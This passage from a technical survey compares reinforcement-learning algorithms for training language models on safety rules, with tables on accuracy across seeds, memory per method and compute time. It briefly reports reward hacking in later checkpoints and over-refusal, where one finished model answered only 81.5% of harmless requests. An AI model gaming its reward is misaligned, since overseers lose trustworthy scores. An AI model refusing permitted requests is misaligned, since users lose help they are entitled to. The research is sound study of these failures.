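The researchers reported the win rate at step 150 because later checkpoints earned higher rewards but scored worse on AlpacaEval. They attribute the decline to reward hacking. DPPO's stable updates did not prevent the decline. For HH-RLHF, the researchers reported only the reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether DPPO reduced violations or over-refusal.

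### Comparing algorithms fairly

Differences between algorithms mean little if two runs of the same algorithm differ just as much. *What Broke & Why* applies a standard formula for the number of runs that each method needs:

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / Δ²

Here Δ is the true difference between the methods and σ is the standard deviation between runs with different random seeds. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a σ of 5 percentage points, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 100 runs per method. With a σ of 1 point, distinguishing a 3% violation rate from a 2% rate takes about 16 runs per method.

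*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a training recipe with only the seed changed and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually report. Testing one finished model on more prompts doesn't measure this variation, and neither does comparing checkpoints from one run.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared algorithms at several model sizes, using about 240 training runs on Qwen2.5 models. Every method used the same software, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. The table shows accuracy on school maths problems. SimPO is a variant of DPO without a reference model, and SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO are the study's three variants of GRPO.

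| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – |
| GSPO | 19.9% | 39.6% | – |
| CISPO | 0.2% | 5.2% | – |

SimPO was the worst offline method on the two smaller models and the best on the largest. At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO beat supervised training by 3.6 points, well beyond the standard deviation of about 0.6 points across three seeds. But on harder maths problems, the gap between the best and worst of five methods shrank from 19.3 points to 0.5. None of 19 DPO variants was significantly better than the original DPO when each was run five times.

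Identical settings may favour some methods over others, because a learning rate that suits DPO may be wrong for CISPO. Li also describes CISPO as working on whole answers, whereas MiniMax's version works on tokens, so Li's version may have failed because of how it was implemented. The online methods used twice as many GPUs per run, and Li did not test them at 7 billion parameters. A software bug also prevented the seeds from taking effect in the original supervised and offline runs. After Li fixed it, the standard deviation for DPO at 3 billion parameters was 2 points.

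Other comparisons have similar weaknesses. On several agent tasks in *AgentGym-RL* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO beat a 7-billion-parameter model trained with REINFORCE++, a variant of REINFORCE that normalises advantages across the whole batch. So the algorithm can matter more than model size, at least when rewards are rare and tasks are long. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) searched widely for good PPO settings and then used them as the starting point for GRPO, which may have favoured PPO.

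### How much of this applies to safety rules

Monteiro Paes and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison on safety, but they measured a reward model's score rather than violations of written rules. Chen and colleagues measured harmful answers and needless refusals, but not for PPO.

The evidence on software mismatch, GSPO and CISPO comes almost entirely from maths, programming and similar tasks. Mismatch arises from the software and the model, so it should also affect training on rules. It may do less harm when answers are short, because errors accumulate over fewer tokens. Reward exploitation is probably a greater risk for rules than for maths, because a judge is more likely to score compliance with a rule incorrectly than a program is to score a numerical answer incorrectly.

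The table combines these findings with the weaknesses of the constrained and offline methods. Its entries for rule training are partly inferred from other tasks.

| Method | Main source of instability | Usual safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Noisy updates from a baseline that ignores the prompt | Large batches and a KL penalty |
| A2C | Oversized steps and critic errors | A low learning rate, gradient rescaling and a KL penalty |
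| PPO | A poor critic and repeated updates on old samples | Clipping, λ close to 1 and normalised advantages |
| RLOO | Noise from small groups | More answers per prompt and a KL penalty in the reward |
| GRPO | Division by a tiny spread, and unreliable token ratios in mixture-of-experts models | Clipping, filtering of uniform groups and routing replay |
| GSPO | Loss of whole answers when the clip range is too tight | A clip range tuned to answer length |
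| CISPO | No limit on how far a token's probability can move | A cap on the gradient's weight and few updates per batch |
| DPPO | Rapid exploitation of reward errors | Independent tests and early stopping |
| Constrained methods | A multiplier that oscillates | Small multiplier steps or a correction for the expected change |
| DPO | Probability moving to answers outside the data | Filtered pairs and fresh samples from the policy |

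## Memory and computing cost, and what developers chose

A developer's hardware can rule out an algorithm, because most methods hold several language models in memory at once. *Back to Basics* counts up to four models for PPO: the policy, the critic, the reference model and the reward model. Adding a separate rule classifier raises the total to as many as five.

### Counting the models

According to Li and colleagues, a model trained with the Adam optimiser needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter, while a frozen model needs 2. The 16 bytes hold the weights, their gradients, a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 GB in training and 14 GB when frozen. The table applies these figures to a set-up with a separate classifier for the rules, where every model has 7 billion parameters.

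| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Fewest new answers per prompt | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, full-size critic | Policy, critic | Reference, reward, rule | 1 | 266 GB |
| A2C, small critic attached to the policy | Policy | Reference, reward, rule | 1 | 154 GB |
| PPO, full-size critic | Policy, critic | Reference, reward, rule | 1 | 266 GB |
| RLOO | Policy | Reference, reward, rule | 2 | 154 GB |
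| GRPO | Policy | Reference, reward, rule | 2 | 154 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 0 | 126 GB |

The critic accounts for the whole difference in memory between PPO and the two group-based methods, but it can be smaller than the policy. *SPPO* (2026) used a critic with 1.5 billion parameters to train a policy with 7 billion. By the same accounting, that critic takes 24 GB, while one the size of the policy would take 112 GB.

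Some of the frozen models don't have to stay in local memory. Training without a KL penalty needs no reference model. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so the developer can compute the reference model's probabilities for them once and then unload the model. A judge on another company's servers takes up no local memory, though the developer pays for each call.

The totals exclude the intermediate results needed to compute gradients and any extra copy of the policy used to generate text. When Li and colleagues stopped training the critic in a set-up with 4-billion-parameter models, peak memory fell by 9.4 GB on each of eight GPUs. The byte count accounts for 7.0 GB of that drop, and intermediate results account for the rest.

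### Sparrow's shared layers

DeepMind ran five models with 70 billion parameters each while training Sparrow: the policy, the reference model, two preference models and the rule classifier. The critic was a small network on top of the policy. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of five separate models would need

5 × 70 billion × 2 bytes = 700 GB

All five models came from Chinchilla, and Glaese and colleagues kept the bottom 64 of its 80 layers frozen in each, so one copy of those layers could serve them all. If every layer holds 1/80 of the parameters, the shared layers take 0.8 × 140 = 112 GB, and the top 16 layers of each model take 0.2 × 140 = 28 GB:

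112 + 5 × 28 = 252 GB

This approximation leaves out the word embeddings and the critic's small network, which are outside the layers, and it covers only the weights. DeepMind spread the models over 64 TPU v3 machines, so sharing cut the memory for weights on each machine from about 11 GB to 4 GB.

Freezing layers also reduces the memory needed for updates. At 16 bytes per trained parameter, training all 80 layers of the policy would take 1,120 GB. Training the top 16 and freezing the rest would take 336 GB. Sparrow's actual figures were lower, because DeepMind used 16-bit arithmetic and Adafactor, an optimiser that stores less than Adam.

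Sharing layers with the policy limits how developers can design the judge. Sparrow's rule classifier had to use the same base model as the policy, and only its top 16 layers could adapt to the rules.

### Low-rank adaptation

In 2023, researchers with far less hardware made PPO affordable with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This technique freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two narrow matrices, so a layer computes

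h_out = (W + (α/k) · B · A) · h_in

Training changes only A and B. The rank k is their narrow dimension, and α is a scaling constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and k is 8, A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) combined LoRA with a shared model. Their method, Hydra-PPO, keeps one frozen model in memory, with one set of LoRA weights for the policy and another for the critic. Switching off both sets recovers the reference model and the reward model. The table gives their figures for Llama-7B on a GPU with 80 GB of memory. The figures for full training are estimates.

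| Version of PPO | Full-size models | Examples at once | Memory for models | Total memory | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 4 | 1 | 111.8 GB | 220 GB | – |
| LoRA | 4 | 1 | 53.2 GB | 68.0 GB | 18.75 |
| Hydra-PPO | 1 | 4 | 15.9 GB | 71.1 GB | 6.47 |

Hydra-PPO used about as much memory as ordinary LoRA but processed four examples at once, which made training almost three times as fast. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, its answers had an average win rate of 55.5% against the other versions, compared with 50.7% for ordinary LoRA. Using one set of LoRA weights for both the policy and the critic saved a little more memory, but the win rate fell to 46.5%, below that of supervised fine-tuning. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, ordinary LoRA did better than Hydra-PPO.

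*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (Sun, Gupta and Iyyer, 2023) reports training LLaMA-7B with PPO and LoRA on two GPUs instead of the eight needed for full training. The LoRA model won 47.5% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, while a publicly released model that used full training won 46.7%. The LoRA model was trained for more steps than the released model, so the result doesn't show that LoRA is better. Without a KL penalty, the LoRA win rate was 48.2%, which suggests that a developer using LoRA may not need the reference model.

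LoRA still saves a lot of memory on newer models. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) estimates that GRPO needs 69.4 GiB to train all of Qwen3.5-4B and 18.6 GiB with LoRA. Both figures are theoretical and leave out the reference model and the software that generates text. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) measured a peak of 50 GB of GPU memory for a GRPO run that took 26 hours on four GPUs. Updating the reward model during the run raised these figures to 62 GB and 29 hours.

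The 2023 studies judged general answer quality, so they don't show whether LoRA's small changes are enough to teach a long list of rules.

### Generation time and group size

A method that fits in memory can still be slow, usually because of text generation. A model writes its tokens one after another, but an update can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites measurements in which generation took roughly 70% or 85% of each training step, and over 90% when answers were long.

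*Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) found a share of 65% to 72%. Speculative decoding, in which a fast drafting method proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together, made whole training steps 1.35 to 1.41 times as fast, with no visible loss of accuracy.

The share can be much lower with PPO, because the critic adds computation. Li and colleagues timed each part of a training step using a policy and a critic with 4 billion parameters each, and 1,024 answers of up to 5,120 tokens. The figures are medians, so they don't add up exactly.

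| Part of the step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Generating the answers | 181 |
| Computing the old policy's probabilities | 43 |
| Computing the critic's predictions | 38 |
| Updating the policy | 160 |
| Updating the critic | 151 |
| Whole step | 582 |

Generation took 31% of the time and the critic about a third. A run of 300 steps used 388 GPU-hours. Li and colleagues also tried freezing a finished critic and using its final prediction as the reward, which reduced this to 281 GPU-hours. But that critic came from earlier training that took 901 GPU-hours, so this method saves compute overall only if the developer reuses the critic several times.

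Sampling a group of answers to each prompt doesn't in itself require more computation. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which trained a safety classifier with GRPO, generated 16 answers to each of 128 prompts, or 2,048 answers per step. PPO could generate the same number by sampling one answer to each of 2,048 different prompts.

Training takes more computation if the developer discards answers. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) compared methods that train on 64 answers per prompt. The policy update took 104 to 115 seconds with every method, so the differences in speed came from how many answers each method generated. DAPO discards any group in which all the answers get the same reward and generates another group to replace it. If a policy breaks a rule in 1% of its answers, DAPO with groups of eight has to generate about 13 times as many answers as the update uses.

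Waiting for the slowest answers can add further delays. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on coding and other tasks that require many steps. The median attempt took about 12 minutes, but in roughly a fifth of training steps, at least one attempt had taken more than six hours. The company therefore kept updating the policy while unfinished attempts continued, so it trained on tokens from a policy that was on average five versions old. Generation used about 80% of the job's computing resources. Short answers to medical questions would cause much less delay.

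### When a critic saves computation

A critic takes time to train, but it can reduce the number of answers needed for a useful update. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, describe the trade-off with a formula for how closely an update points in the direction of the true policy gradient:

expected cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

A cosine of 1 means the update points in exactly the right direction. B is the number of answers in the batch. The alignment c is the cosine the method would reach with unlimited answers, and errors in a critic can lower it. The noise scale ν measures how much the gradient varies between answers, relative to its average size.

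Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 100, while a method without a critic has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 1,000. With 64 answers, PPO's expected cosine is 0.50 and the other method's is 0.25. With 4,096 answers, PPO reaches 0.79 and the other method 0.90. The two are equal at 1,500 answers.

Wei and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to complete command-line tasks. PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512, and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At the largest batch size, 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation. On maths problems, PPO also led with very small batches but lost its lead with large ones.

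The command-line results come from one training run per setting, and the critics had access to the hidden tests used for grading. A critic used to train a model on a ban might not have such useful information. The type of critic also matters, because GRPO caught up with PPO sooner when PPO relied heavily on the critic's predictions made partway through an answer.

When violations are rare, a critic that only supplies a baseline still leaves a lot of noise. In the toy policy with one adjustable number, the noise scale is roughly 1 divided by the violation rate, even with a perfect baseline. It is about 100 when the policy breaks the rule in 1% of answers, and about 10,000 when it does so in 0.01%. Adversarial prompts can reduce this noise further because they make violations more common.

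### Judging, tuning and reranking

Judging can take a lot of computation when every rule needs its own call. With 2,048 answers per step and 23 rules, a judge would receive 47,104 requests each step. Sparrow's classifier avoided most of that work by processing each dialogue once for all the rules. For a 1,000-token dialogue and a 40-token question per rule, separate calls would process 23 × 1,040 = 23,920 tokens. Processing the dialogue only once reduces this to 1,000 + 23 × 40 = 1,920.

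The judge's size also affects how much computation training takes. The judge in *Paved with True Intents* had 27 billion parameters and the policy had 8 billion. Li and colleagues count about 2 operations per parameter for reading a token and about 6 for training on it. The judge therefore needs about 54 billion operations to read a token once, slightly more than the 48 billion needed to train the policy on it. A judge that writes out its reasoning before each verdict needs even more.

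Judging often takes a small share of a run's time and money. *RollPacker* (2025) measured a run with a language model as judge, in which generation took 71% of the time, training 22% and judging 7%. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), which trained chat models on safety with GRPO, the judge calls for a run cost $1.60 to $2.20. The training reduced the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench to 4.0% in one run on a Llama model and 15.3% in another. But all 15 saved versions of that model were less helpful than the original until the researchers added a reward for helpfulness, so leaving out the helpfulness judge to save money would be a mistake.

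Tuning multiplies the computing needed. Telling a 3% violation rate from a 2% rate takes about 16 runs for one algorithm at one group of settings. At 388 GPU-hours per run, that would be about 6,200 GPU-hours. An algorithm that works at its default settings can therefore need less computing overall than one that has faster steps but needs tuning.

Reranking moves computation from training to use. Sparrow generated and scored eight candidates for every reply. Li and colleagues' 300-step training run generated 307,200 answers. A deployed model writing seven extra candidates per message would pass that total after about 44,000 messages. Reranking makes financial sense for a small service, a test, or a few risky topics, but a popular chatbot would soon spend more on it than on training.

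### What developers have disclosed

DeepMind's account of Sparrow is unusually complete because it includes both the algorithm, A2C, and the rule signal, a classifier. The shared layers help explain why using a critic was practical at this size.

OpenAI's researchers said they used PPO in their 2024 experiments with Rule-Based Rewards. OpenAI has also described the safety reward for GPT-5, and Anthropic described its preference model in *Constitutional AI*. The GPT-5 reward and Anthropic's preference model would both work with A2C, PPO, RLOO or GRPO, so readers can't infer the algorithm from the reward's design.

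None of these publications identifies the algorithm used for safety training in the current Claude, GPT or Gemini models. The phrase "reinforcement learning" in a system card would not identify it either, because the term covers methods with and without a critic. A company's earlier use of PPO is weak evidence about its current models, because many developers have since changed methods.

According to Wei and colleagues, early RLHF systems mostly used PPO, but open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO. They cited lower memory use, simpler software and unreliable critics. Li and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen3 and models from Moonshot's Kimi team and MiniMax among the recent systems trained without a critic. Alibaba's researchers later introduced GSPO, and MiniMax introduced CISPO.

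These choices mainly concern reasoning, programming and agent tasks, so they don't establish which algorithm the same companies use to train models on prohibited behaviour. Not all developers have moved away from critics. The research institute Ai2 used PPO to train Tülu 3, and several groups have recently tried to make critics more reliable.

Reflection AI recently published a detailed account of its safety training. It trained a separate safety model, then used distillation to combine it with a model trained on agent tasks. The safety model first learned from supervised examples, which another model wrote with the company's safety policy in its prompt. A judge removed answers that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Reflection AI then left the policy out of the prompt during training, much as ThinkSafe leaves out its instruction to refuse.

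In the reinforcement learning stage, a judge passed an answer if it helped with a harmless request, or if it refused or redirected a harmful one. The judge's information depended on the task:

- for a conversation with several turns, it saw the earlier messages;
- for a jailbreak, it saw the harmful request from which the attack had been built;
- for a task with tools, it saw the earlier messages and a description of the unsafe action.

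This context makes some violations much easier to recognise. A request hidden in a code or placed among harmless questions may look innocent to a judge that hasn't been given the attacker's aim.

Reflection AI used five harmful tasks for every harmless one, and left out tasks that the model already handled reliably after supervised training. Across its training rounds, reinforcement learning tended to make the model better at refusing harmful requests and worse at answering harmless ones, while distillation tended to do the reverse. In the company's own conversational test, the finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests but answered only 81.5% of harmless ones, even though the reward penalised over-refusal.
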